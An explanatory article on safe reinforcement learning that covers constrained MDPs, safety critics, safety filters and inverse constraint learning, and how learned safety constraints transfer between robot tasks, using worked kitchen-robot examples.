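# Transfer of learned safety constraints across tasks in safe reinforcement learning

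## What is a safety constraint, and what does it mean to transfer one?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent also has something to avoid, such as a collision or a fall. A safety constraint specifies what the agent must avoid and how much of it, if any, is tolerable. Transferring a constraint means taking what the agent learned about it in one task (the source task) and using it in another (the target task).

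*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. In this example, a state is a description of the kitchen at one moment, including where the plates are, where the robot's arm is and how fast the arm is moving. An action is a movement of the arm or the gripper. The dynamics are how the state changes in response to an action. For example, a plate falls when the gripper opens, and a wet plate slips more easily than a dry one. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. The reward is a number that scores how well each step serves the chore. A new chore changes the reward, but the kitchen and the ban on broken plates stay the same.

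One could also subtract points from the reward for every plate that breaks. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) gives two reasons against this. First, a designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce the level of safety she wants. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a penalty that yields a safe policy at the end of training does not ensure that the agent behaves safely during training. The paper proposes putting safety in a cost function separate from the reward.

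### Reward, cost and the multiplier

The usual way to write this down is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It contains the states, actions, dynamics and reward of an ordinary decision problem, and adds a cost function $c$, which assigns a cost to each state and action, and a limit $d$. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

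Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward in one run of the task (an episode) when the agent follows $\pi$, and $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost. Many versions discount later rewards and costs. A problem with several constraints has a cost function and a limit for each.

Most algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning cannot handle a side condition, so a common approach is to fold it into the objective with a weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier:

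$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda \, \big( J_c(\pi) - d \big).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, which leaves an ordinary problem with reward $r - \lambda c$. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the two problems have the same optimal value under mild conditions. This approach differs from a fixed penalty because training adjusts $\lambda$. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. With a fixed fine, reckless driving may be profitable. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the fine rises until the car meets it.

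A small case, with invented numbers, shows the mechanism. Each evening the robot has three ways of dealing with the dishes.

| What the robot does | Reward | Expected plates broken |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the dishes where they are | 0 | 0 |
| Carries plates one at a time | 6 | 0.1 |
| Carries plates in a stack | 10 | 0.5 |

Suppose the owner will accept 0.2 broken plates per evening on average. Always stacking breaks more than that, while always carrying plates one at a time leaves some of the limit unused. The best policy is to stack on one evening in four, chosen at random. This breaks 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2 plates per evening on average and earns 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7.

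The penalised version scores each option as its reward minus $\lambda$ times its breakages. With $\lambda$ below 10, stacking scores highest. Between 10 and 60, carrying the dishes one at a time does. Above 60, the robot leaves the dishes alone, which is the "learns nothing" case that Ray and colleagues had in mind. At exactly 10, stacking and carrying singly both score 5, and the robot has no reason to prefer the right mixture over either of them. More generally, some CMDPs have only randomised optimal policies, while an ordinary decision problem always has an optimal policy without randomness. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference in its proofs.

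The robot's second chore is to clear the table between courses while guests wait. Speed is worth more here, so stacking earns 14 instead of 10, but the plates are as fragile as before. If the designer carries over the old penalty of 10 per plate, the robot stacks every evening (14 − 5 = 9, against 6 − 1 = 5) and breaks 0.5 plates, two and a half times the limit. If the designer instead carries over the cost function and the limit, and lets training find the multiplier again, $\lambda$ becomes 20 and the robot stacks one evening in four, as before. Each task needs its own multiplier because the multiplier depends on the reward.

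### Hard and soft constraints

Liu and colleagues call a constraint hard when its limit equals the lowest cost that any course of events could have, which in practice is nearly always zero, and soft when the limit is higher. A limit of 0.2 is therefore soft. It restricts an average, so the robot meets it whether it breaks one plate every five evenings or drops a pile of twenty on one evening in a hundred.

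Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm, and researchers have proposed many alternatives. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven formulations, including a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, a limit on total cost that must hold with probability one, and a limit that must hold at every step. Stricter formulations usually reduce the reward an agent can obtain. With a hard constraint, some of these distinctions disappear, because cost is never negative and so can average zero only if it is zero every time, with probability one.

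Under a hard constraint, the robot in the worked case could only leave the dishes where they are. Hard constraints are practical where some useful policy can reach zero cost. Soft constraints pose a different problem in transfer, because the limit is set for an episode of a certain length. A budget of 0.2 plates for a family dinner is much stricter when the target task is a banquet, even though the cost function and the budget are unchanged.

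### What can be carried over, and what can change

Ray and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that constraints would transfer between tasks better than rewards do. They argued that a reward for assembling one product gives little information about how to assemble another, but a cost for striking a human is relevant whatever the agent is building. They did not test this with an experiment, but it is plausible for a cost function that somebody has written down or learned accurately. An agent may also carry over things other than a cost function, and not all of them are equally likely to transfer well.

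A cost function is the most explicit thing an agent can carry over to a new task. It can be very simple. For example, *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses one that equals 1 whenever a robot leaves a designated region and another that equals 1 whenever it comes too close to an obstacle. A designer can write a cost function by hand or infer it from demonstrations by an expert who obeyed the constraint. The agent can also transfer a safety critic, which is a learned estimate of the probability that an action leads to failure later on. It can keep a whole policy, or a set of skills, which are short stretches of behaviour, such as a safe grip, that it recombines for the new task. Finally, it can transfer an initialisation, which is a set of starting values for a network, trained on many tasks so that the network adapts to the next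 one after little experience. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) calls this approach meta-reinforcement learning and describes its aim as quick adaptation to new decision problems or new dynamics.

The target task can differ from the source in its goal. This is the mildest change, and Kim and colleagues study it using tasks that have different rewards but the same dynamics and constraint. The dynamics can also differ, for example if the plates are wet. The agent's body can differ if the owner buys a robot with slower arms, which changes both the available actions and their effects. Finally, the constraint itself can differ. In Liu and colleagues' example of cars merging on a highway, a short gap is acceptable in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but a longer one is necessary at speed or in bad weather.

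The table shows which combinations could work in principle, based on what each object contains. It does not show how well any method works in practice.

| Carried over | New goal | New dynamics | New body | New constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost function | Yes | Yes, if it describes outcomes | Yes, if it does not refer to the old body | No |
| Safety critic | Where it has seen similar states and behaviour | Only for small changes | Only if the new body has similar abilities | No |
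| Policy | As a guide, rarely as a solution | With a safety margin | Rarely | Only if the old behaviour still complies |
| Skills | Yes, in new combinations | With a safety margin | Rarely | Only if each skill still complies |
| Initialisation | If training varied the goal | If training varied the dynamics | If training varied the body | If training varied the constraint |

The top two rows differ because states in which failure has already happened are distinct from states in which it is inevitable. A broken plate is a failure in any kitchen, but whether a falling plate will break depends on whether the robot is quick enough to catch it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) separates these two sets of states and explains that only the second depends on the dynamics. In the paper's simulations of a car-like robot, the second set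 grew when the robot had less control over its speed and turning. The paper compares the first set to a reward function and the second to a value function (an estimate of future reward), which makes it easier to find a good policy but is harder to move to another problem. A safety critic is like the value function in this comparison.

A safety margin can sometimes keep a policy safe under new dynamics. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies a policy that learns in a simplified model of a system and then runs on the full system with no further learning (zero-shot transfer). The paper proves a lower bound on the probability that the full system stays safe up to a given time. The bound is tighter when a low-level controller tracks its commands more closely. To get a particular probability of safety after transfer, a designer can impose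 a stricter constraint in the simplified model. This is useful when the structure and size of the mismatch between the model and the full system are known, which they are not when a robot handles wet plates for the first time.

An initialisation looks like the most adaptable option in the table, but it needs some experience of the target task before it fits, and the robot may break plates while gathering that experience.

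### What studies measure

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) defines transfer learning in the usual way for this field, as using knowledge from the source task to speed up learning on the target task. For a constraint, speed is secondary. An agent that knows nothing about plates has to break some to learn that it should avoid breaking them, and the main attraction of transfer is that it might spare the agent that stage. Checking whether it does requires counting constraint violations during learning.

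Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the reward of the final policy, the cost of the final policy, and the average cost over the whole of training, which they call the cost rate. *SafeDreamer* (2023) computes the last two from different data. It evaluates the final policy over ten episodes of 1,000 steps, with learning switched off, and computes the cost rate from training alone, as the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps. For policies that learn under one set of dynamics and continue under another, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) reports the largest cumulative cost at any point in training on the true dynamics. This is stricter than an average, which can hide a single very bad episode. Its method, SOOPER, stayed within the limit on all five of its simulated tasks.

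An evaluation must also measure lost reward, because a robot can avoid breaking plates by never touching them. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of benchmark tasks, reports reward as a fraction of what an unconstrained learner earns and cost as a fraction of the limit. On that scale, the best policy in the first chore scores 0.7 for reward and 1.0 for cost. A robot that always carries plates one at a time scores 0.6 for reward and 0.5 for cost, so it is safer than the owner asked for but slower than the best policy.

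Why a safe final policy does not imply safe learning is easiest to see by running the multiplier on the first chore. In the algorithm that Kim and colleagues set out, $\lambda$ starts at zero, the agent finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$, and then $\lambda$ changes in proportion to the gap between actual cost and limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta \, (J_c(\pi) - d)\big).$$

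This example uses a step size $\eta$ of 10 and ignores any plates that break while the robot searches for each policy. In the first four rounds $\lambda$ is 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the robot stacks every time, breaking 0.5 plates a round. Then $\lambda$ reaches 12 and the robot carries plates one at a time. That keeps breakages below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls to 11, then 10 (where the two policies tie and we assume the robot still carries plates one at a time), then 9, where the robot stacks again. From then on, the robot repeatedly stacks for one round and carries plates one at a time for three. The algorithm returns a random draw from all its rounds, and after many rounds this mixture breaks 0.2 plates on average and earns 7, which is exactly the right answer. However, the robot breaks 0.3 plates per round over the first twelve rounds, and it keeps exceeding the limit every fourth round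 indefinitely.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues analyse this problem in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024). Earlier guarantees for multiplier methods summed violations over all episodes and let an over-cautious episode cancel a dangerous one, so an algorithm could be unsafe every second episode and still have a total violation of zero. They instead count only the amount by which each episode exceeds the limit. In the cycle above, the cancelling sum over four rounds is 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, while the stricter total is 0.3. They also prove that a modified multiplier method, which damps the oscillation, keeps this stricter total growing more slowly than the number of episodes. The unmodified methods failed to do so in their small test environments. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) requires every episode to meet the limit, for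 a restricted class of problems.

Wachi and colleagues sort methods by when they guarantee safety. Many widely used algorithms, mostly those that limit total cost, aim for safety only once training has converged. A learner that starts from scratch may also end with a safe policy, so a transfer study that reports only the final policy cannot show that the transferred constraint made training any safer.

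## Can a safety critic trained on one task protect an agent learning another?

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a safety critic where failures did little harm, then used it to restrict an agent learning a harder task. Their method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), made learning the harder task considerably safer, as measured by the number of failures during training, though the new tasks were closely related to the old ones.

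### How SQRL trains and uses its critic

The only safety information SQRL needs is a label $I(s)$, which is 1 if the agent has failed in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. It is easy to tell that a robot has fallen over, but hard to list in advance every posture and speed that leads to a fall. The critic has to work backwards from the label to the actions that came before. It gives each state $s$ and action $a$ a value that satisfies

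$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1 - I(s)\big)\, \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\big[ Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a') \big],$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of one step in terms of the next. The value is 1 in a failure state. Everywhere else it is the average value at the next step, multiplied by $\gamma$. An action that is certain to cause a failure $k$ steps later therefore has the value $\gamma^k$. A neural network learns these values by reducing the gap between the two sides of the equation on recorded steps.

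By default, the discount is 0.7 and the agent may not take actions with a critic value above 0.1. A failure that is certain to happen in six steps has a value of 0.12, so the action is blocked, but at seven steps the value is 0.08 and the action is allowed. The critic therefore warns only of failures in the near future, and a threshold of 0.1 does not limit the chance of failing in an episode to 10%. For example, a policy with a 4% risk of failure at every step always has a value of about 0.085, so it never reaches the threshold, but it fails within 30 steps 71% of the time.

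To apply the threshold, the algorithm samples several actions from the policy, discards (or "masks") those whose value is above the threshold, and picks one of the rest, favouring those that are more probable under the policy. If every sampled action is above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest value. In the experiments, these fallback actions usually steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode.

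An action's risk also depends on what the agent does afterwards. Suppose the kitchen robot lifts a plate gently early in training and then swings its arm at random. The plate breaks, and the critic learns that gentle lifting is dangerous. A critic trained on all of the agent's early experience would therefore overestimate risk. SQRL instead trains the critic on recent episodes in which the masked policy chose the actions, so a careful lift is usually followed by more careful behaviour. During this training, SQRL also favours actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, because they give the most information about where the boundary lies.

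The implementation departs from this design only in sampling the next action from the unmasked policy when it computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. It does this since a new critic rates nearly everything as dangerous, and the mask would reject most of the safe actions that lead to more reward. The trained critic therefore estimates the risk of a policy somewhere between the masked and unmasked ones.

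For the target task, the agent starts from its pretrained policy and receives a new reward. The mask still applies, and the objective gains a term $\nu\,(\epsilon - Q_{\text{safe}})$, where $\epsilon$ is the threshold and $\nu$ is a Lagrange multiplier. This term encourages the policy to propose actions that pass the mask. The published algorithm does not update the critic during this phase.

### The three experiments

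All three experiments were simulated. In the first, an agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal on the far side of two lava pits. It could take a narrow bridge between the pits or a longer, safer route around them. With SQRL, the agent fell into the lava only 1% of the time during learning. The other methods also found good policies eventually, but they were not safe while learning.

The second experiment used a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and now had to reach 0.4. With SQRL's safety critic, it fell about 5% of the time during learning. An agent without the critic fell about three times as often. Both agents started with the same pretraining, so the transferred policy alone cannot explain the difference. SQRL also learned faster and more steadily, since falls interrupted its practice less.

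In the third, a five-fingered hand learned to rotate a cube a quarter turn and then had to rotate it an eighth of a turn further. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method in the comparison, but the agent without a critic became better at turning it. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the SQRL policy as overly cautious on this task. A critic trained on smaller rotations could plausibly cause this, because larger ones require finger positions that were rare or risky in the first task.

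Another version of the walking experiment kept the goal the same but raised the friction under the robot's feet by 25%. The paper reports that SQRL works there too but gives no failure rate, so this is weaker evidence than the result for the change of speed.

The threshold gives a designer some control over how cautious the agent is. On the lava task, a threshold of 0.05 sent the agent around the pits, while 0.2 let it pass between them. But the designer has to choose the threshold and the discount during pretraining, because trying different values on the target task would be unsafe.

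These results include only failures on the target task. The agent also fails during pretraining, which for the walking robot lasted 500,000 steps, as long as the fine-tuning. Those failures are acceptable if pretraining happens in a simulator or with a slow robot under supervision, which is how the method is meant to be used. The bigger limitation is that the tasks were so similar. In each pair, the agent kept the same body and had to avoid the same kind of accident, and walking a third faster is a much smaller change than switching from making sandwiches to clearing tables.

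### What the guarantee assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, every policy an SQRL agent uses while learning the target task has a discounted failure probability below the threshold. They make these assumptions only for the proof, not for the experiments.

Two of them restrict the environment. First, every non-failure state must have at least one action that could lead to another non-failure state. A plate one centimetre above the floor violates this, because nothing the robot does can save it. Second, any action that can lead straight to a failure state must do so with a probability above the threshold. This excludes small, repeated risks like the 4% in the example above. It probably also excludes most physical robots, since their motors and sensors always leave some small chance of error.

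The third assumption is that the critic's estimates are exactly right for every state and action the agent has experienced. But SQRL defines the correct estimate using the dynamics of the source task. Suppose, hypothetically, that a grip has a 5% chance of dropping a dry plate at the next step and a 30% chance of dropping a wet one. A perfect critic for dry plates gives this grip a value of 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, well under the threshold. For wet plates the value should be 0.21, so the agent should not use the grip. More practice with dry plates would not correct the estimate for wet ones. The proof applies the critic's estimates to the target task, which is valid only if the dynamics are the same.

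A new goal can cause a milder version of the problem even when the dynamics stay the same. The critic for the walking robot estimates what happens if the robot leans forward and keeps walking at 0.3 metres per second. If the new goal is to walk at 0.4 metres per second, the same lean may end in a fall.

Researchers have since tried to build in a safety margin for changed dynamics. *SPiDR* (2025) trains an agent in simulators with varied dynamics and raises the cost wherever their predictions of the next state differ. It reports that the agent then met its constraints on real tasks, even when the simulators were badly wrong. Because this method changes the cost before training, it cannot repair an already trained critic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) instead trains several critics and combines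 their estimates conservatively. The simulated four-legged robot had fewer catastrophic failures under pushes, noisy actions and changed terrain, and its reward remained competitive.

The last assumption is coverage, meaning that the pretraining data include the states and actions the agent meets in the target task. This is hard to satisfy because a new task worth learning requires something new. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) shows how much a gap in coverage can harm policies trained on data collected under a safety filter, which replaces unsafe actions with safer ones. One policy, trained with three agents and four obstacles, collided in 8% of episodes in that setting once the filter was removed. With 16 agents it collided in every episode, because its data contained no crowded near-collisions. An extra training step that taught policies to imitate a filtered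 controller cut the 16-agent collision rate to between 2% and 13%. The paper tests policies rather than critics, but a critic trained on the same data would also lack examples of crowds.

SQRL's remedy for pessimism makes coverage harder, since a masked policy avoids many of the actions that the critic may later have to rate. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which the critic learns only from a policy whose sole aim is to stay safe. When a robot handles a bag, such a policy may never grasp it. The critic then has almost no data on actions such as dragging the bag along the table, which it must rate once the robot has a task. SQRL's critic learns from a policy that pursues a reward and prefers borderline actions, which widens coverage, but only around the source task.

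Problems arise even when the agent only moves from recorded data to live practice. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) found that directly fine-tuning a pretrained policy and its value estimates often gave poor results, and that training sometimes failed completely. Most recorded actions in such datasets are safe and have zero cost. Many algorithms for learning from recorded data also deliberately overestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions, which discourages exploration later. The agent must also find a suitable Lagrange multiplier, because the earlier training does not supply a precise one.

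### Recovery and conservative estimates

When the critic gives a warning, the agent can switch to a different policy instead of picking another action from the same one. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) train a second policy solely to reduce the estimated risk. A task policy pursues the reward, and the recovery policy takes over for any step where the estimated risk of the proposed action is too high. The task policy learns from the outcome as if its own proposal had caused it. Without this relabelling, it would not connect its proposals with what followed, and in the experiments it then rarely completed the task.

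Both the critic and the recovery policy begin with recorded examples of violations. In the navigation tasks, these came from steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. Recovery RL's ratio of completed tasks to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's across six simulated domains. On a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the ratio was 3 times higher, based on three runs per method. The competing methods that used a safety critic, including a version of SQRL, received the same pretraining data, so the advantage comes from how the agent responds to the critic's warning.

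In another of the paper's tests, the robot had to pull one block out from among others without toppling any. Leaving out the pretraining did much more harm than freezing the critic and recovery policy afterwards, so a fixed critic can evidently be useful. A thousand recorded steps were enough for good performance, although the main experiments used 20,000. In most domains, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred, so the critic had usually detected the danger and the recovery had failed. However, the recorded violations came from the environment in which the agent then learned. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that data from other tasks in that environment would also work, but they did not test this. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) uses a similar division of labour to fine-tune robots that handle objects, but predicts near-future cost with a learned model of the environment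 instead of the critic.

Another approach is to make the critic err on the side of caution. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic that overestimates the probability of failure. While the critic learns, an extra term raises its estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. An action that the data do not cover therefore tends to look dangerous. They prove that after each update, with high probability, the new policy's expected failure probability is at most

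$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left( \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C \sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta \right).$$

Here $\chi$ is the designer's limit, $\zeta$ is the sampling error and $\Delta$ measures the deliberate overestimation. The fraction inside the brackets depends on $\delta$, which caps how much one update can change the policy, and on $\epsilon_C$, which measures how much the new policy's actions can alter the risk in any one state. The bound tightens with more overestimation and loosens with larger updates. With a common discount of 0.99, dividing by $1-\gamma$ twice multiplies the effect of an update by about 10,000, so the bound is too loose to be informative unless updates are tiny or the overestimation is large.

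In five simulated domains, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods. Some failures occurred even when the limit was set to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Average failures fell below the limit after about 500 episodes. A pretrained critic might prevent some of those early failures, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues did not transfer theirs to a different task.

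### A warning as an input

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, found that filtering actions with a conservative critic helped an agent meet its constraints, but the agent performed its task poorly. They propose giving the policy information about danger without forbidding any actions. From the current state, their steps-to-cost model estimates how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state, giving a probability for each range of steps up to a fixed horizon. The policy receives these probabilities as an extra input.

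Mani and colleagues also differ from SQRL in training on experience from many policies, because they want the model to describe the state rather than one policy's behaviour. In their comparison, this worked better than training only on the current policy's behaviour. A single number for the current policy's failure risk gave no benefit, as the base algorithm already estimated it. Old, reckless behaviour can still make a state look worse than it is, as Srinivasan and colleagues feared. But the steps-to-cost model does not block actions, so the policy can learn to discount exaggerated estimates of danger, which is probably why both methods can work despite their opposite choices about data.

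Without transfer, adding the model to a standard constrained algorithm raised its reward on a navigation task from 6.25 to 11.63 and lowered its cost rate by about 7%. In the source task for the transfer test, a simulated robot had to press buttons in the right order while avoiding hazards and moving objects. In the target task, it had to reach a goal without entering costly regions. This change is larger than any in the SQRL experiments because both the goal and the hazards differ.

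Even when frozen, the transferred model helped the agent learn faster and meet its constraint sooner than the base algorithm, which had no such model. But an agent that trained a new model on the target task ended up performing better, because the unsafe states were distributed differently in the two tasks. Fine-tuning the transferred model removed most of this disadvantage, and the agent still met the constraint sooner than when it started from scratch. The frozen model also helped when the policy was transferred with it, and fine-tuning again improved both learning speed and safety.

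This is good evidence that knowledge about danger can carry over to a different goal, although it comes from a single pair of tasks in the same simulator. Mani and colleagues acknowledge that the model rates the start of a long, one-way track that ends in disaster as safe, because the disaster is many steps away. SQRL's discount has the same effect.

### Learning what to avoid without a failure label

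All of these methods depend on a signal that tells the agent when it has failed or incurred a cost. *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues, 2019) tries to do without such a signal. Its premise is that an action that is bad in every known task is probably bad in the next one. The tasks share states, actions and dynamics, and differ only in reward.

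The method starts from the learned value functions of several tasks. For each task $i$, it measures how much worse an action is than the best action in the same state, relative to the value of that best action:

$$w_i(s,a) = \left| \frac{Q_i^*(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q_i^*(s,a')}{\max_{a'} Q_i^*(s,a')} \right|.$$

It then multiplies the average of these scores by a measure of their consistency across tasks, which equals 1 when all the scores are the same. An action counts as undesirable if the product exceeds a threshold. With four tasks, an action that scores 0.5 in each has a product of 0.5, while one that scores 1 in a single task and 0 in the others has a product of about 0.23. The paper uses a threshold of 0.35 in its main gridworld, so only the first action would count as undesirable there.

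For each undesirable action, the method infers the reward the old tasks gave and uses it to train a new value function, which serves as the prior. If the agent proposes an action while exploring a new task that has a below-average value under the prior for that state, it picks another action with 95% probability.

Karimpanal and colleagues derive how much this helps. Let $|A|$ be the number of actions available in a state, $U$ the number of unsafe ones, $\rho$ the probability of using the prior, and $C$ its correctness, meaning the share of unsafe actions that it recognises. Compared with ordinary random exploration, the probability of an unsafe exploratory action is multiplied by

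$$1 - \frac{\rho\,(|A|\,C - U)}{|A| - U}.$$

With four actions, one of them unsafe, and a prior that is 90% correct, the result is 0.18, so the agent explores unsafely less than a fifth as often as it would without the prior. A prior that is 25% correct makes no difference. A less accurate one makes unsafe exploration more likely, by about 32% if the prior is always wrong.

Agents with the prior hit fewer obstacles and learned faster in a gridworld with four known goals and one new one. The prior also reduced visits to water in an island gridworld and contact with hazards in Safety Gym. In Safety Gym, a constrained algorithm was much safer than the agents with the prior, but it had direct access to the costs and made little progress on the task.

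The weakness of the approach is that an action can be bad in every known task without being dangerous. If every known goal lies to the north, walking south is undesirable in every known task but safe. In the main gridworld, most but not all of the actions that the method identified led to collisions.

Karimpanal and colleagues also changed the layout of that gridworld. In three versions with added or removed obstacles, the old prior was a better starting point for learning a new one than no prior. In a fourth, they moved most obstacles two squares up and to the right, and the old prior became slightly worse than none. They conclude that such a prior is transferable to some extent but not in general. The test measured the prior's initial prediction error on each new layout and did not count how many collisions a poorly fitting prior would cause.

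### One safety filter for several tasks

More recent work often separates safety from the task altogether. One motive is that safe behaviour seems hard to transfer within a task policy. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky and Slor, 2026) argues this from theory and experiments. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a filter that works from camera images and can override any task policy.

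*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that this separation need not reduce reward. If a filter guarantees that the agent never leaves the safe set, the agent can optimize task reward alone and still approach the best safe policy. The same filter must stay on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the filter on throughout, so that the task policy learns strategies that rarely trigger it. Its filter first searches for a safe action close to the proposed one and switches to a fallback policy if it finds none. However, a learned critic cannot guarantee that the agent stays in the safe set in a new task unless its estimates remain correct there.

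*CrossSafe* (2026) provides some of the most detailed figures on how a shared filter performs outside its training conditions. It trains one filter for five tasks and several robot arms, then tests it on an arm not used in training. The table shows the paper's measure of unsafe outcomes, in per cent, averaged over the five tasks.

| Robot arm | No filter | Filter trained with this arm | Filter trained without it |
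|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4 | 13.3 | 44.4 |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Piper | 51.6 | 29.3 | 56.0 |

Averaged over the arms, the filter lowers the rate from 64% to 40% when it has trained with the arm and to 50% when it has not. It therefore keeps more than half of its benefit on arms it has not trained with, but the results vary by arm. On the Aloha-AgileX arm, it loses over half of its improvement, and it makes Piper less safe than having no filter. The filter helps the Franka-Panda arm, which has seven joints where the others have six, only a little in either case. The experiment held out arms but not tasks, so it does not show how well the filter would work on a new task.

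## Can constraints be inferred from demonstrations and reused for new goals?

A safety critic learns from failures, so someone must let the agent fail or supply a record of failures. Inverse constraint learning instead uses demonstrations by an expert who stays safe. Suppose a person carries plates from the kitchen to the dining table and always walks around a rug, although crossing it would be quicker. If the task rewards only speed, she probably avoids the rug for a reason the reward leaves out, such as the risk of tripping. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) gives the strict form of this inference. If a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in one episode) scores better on the task objective than the expert's and satisfies every known constraint, it must violate an unknown one, because otherwise an optimal expert would have taken it.

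A robot can learn constraints from demonstrations without any examples of unsafe behavior. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026), for example, learns collision-avoidance constraints for a quadcopter and a swimmer. But if a demonstrator walks around a rug when crossing it would be quicker, the robot can infer only that something about the quicker route is off limits. It could be the rug, the doorway behind it or the speed of crossing.

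### The learning loop

Most methods search for the constraint by repeatedly comparing the expert with a learner. The learner knows the reward and starts with no constraint. In the version that Qadri and colleagues analyse, each round has two steps, shown here for a single task:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \;\; \text{subject to} \;\; J_{\hat c}(\pi) \le \delta, \qquad\quad \hat c \leftarrow \arg\max_{c} \; J_c(\hat\pi) - J_c(\pi_E).$$

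The left-hand step is an ordinary constrained problem, in which the learner finds its best policy $\hat\pi$ under the current cost function $\hat c$ and a limit $\delta$. The right-hand step looks for the cost function that penalises the learner most relative to the expert's policy $\pi_E$. In practice, this means training a classifier to distinguish the learner's states from the expert's. The loop ends when the learner behaves like the expert. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the same two steps in a method for building safe controllers.

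Liu and colleagues illustrate the process on a grid where the agent's task is to reach a goal by the shortest path, but the expert takes a detour. In the first round, the learner goes straight to the goal. The expert never visits part of that path, so the learner marks that part as forbidden. It repeats this with the shortest remaining path each round, until only the expert's detour is left. The process can be slow because every round requires training a policy.

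### How much to forbid

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the comparison into a question of probability. They assume that the expert usually takes high-reward trajectories but sometimes takes worse ones. If $C$ is the set of forbidden states and actions, the probability of an allowed trajectory $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ is

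$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\xi')},$$

and a forbidden trajectory has probability zero. This is the maximum-entropy model, which researchers first used to infer rewards. A ban on a trajectory that nobody demonstrated makes $Z(C)$ smaller, and so makes every demonstration more probable. The effect is largest when the banned trajectory has a high reward. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability from the unconstrained model without ruling out any demonstration.

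Suppose that in the kitchen, crossing the rug has a reward of 4, walking around it 3, and going out through the garden 0. The person makes five trips and walks around the rug every time.

| Banned routes | Probability of walking around the rug on one trip | On all five trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 0.1% |
| Garden | 27% | 0.1% |
| Rug | 95% | 78% |
| Rug and garden | 100% | 100% |

A ban on the rug alone explains nearly everything in the demonstrations. But a ban on both the rug and the garden fits them best, even though there is hardly any evidence against the garden, because someone in a hurry would avoid it anyway. Scobee and Sastry point out that an unrestricted search always ends with a ban on every state and action that the demonstrations lack.

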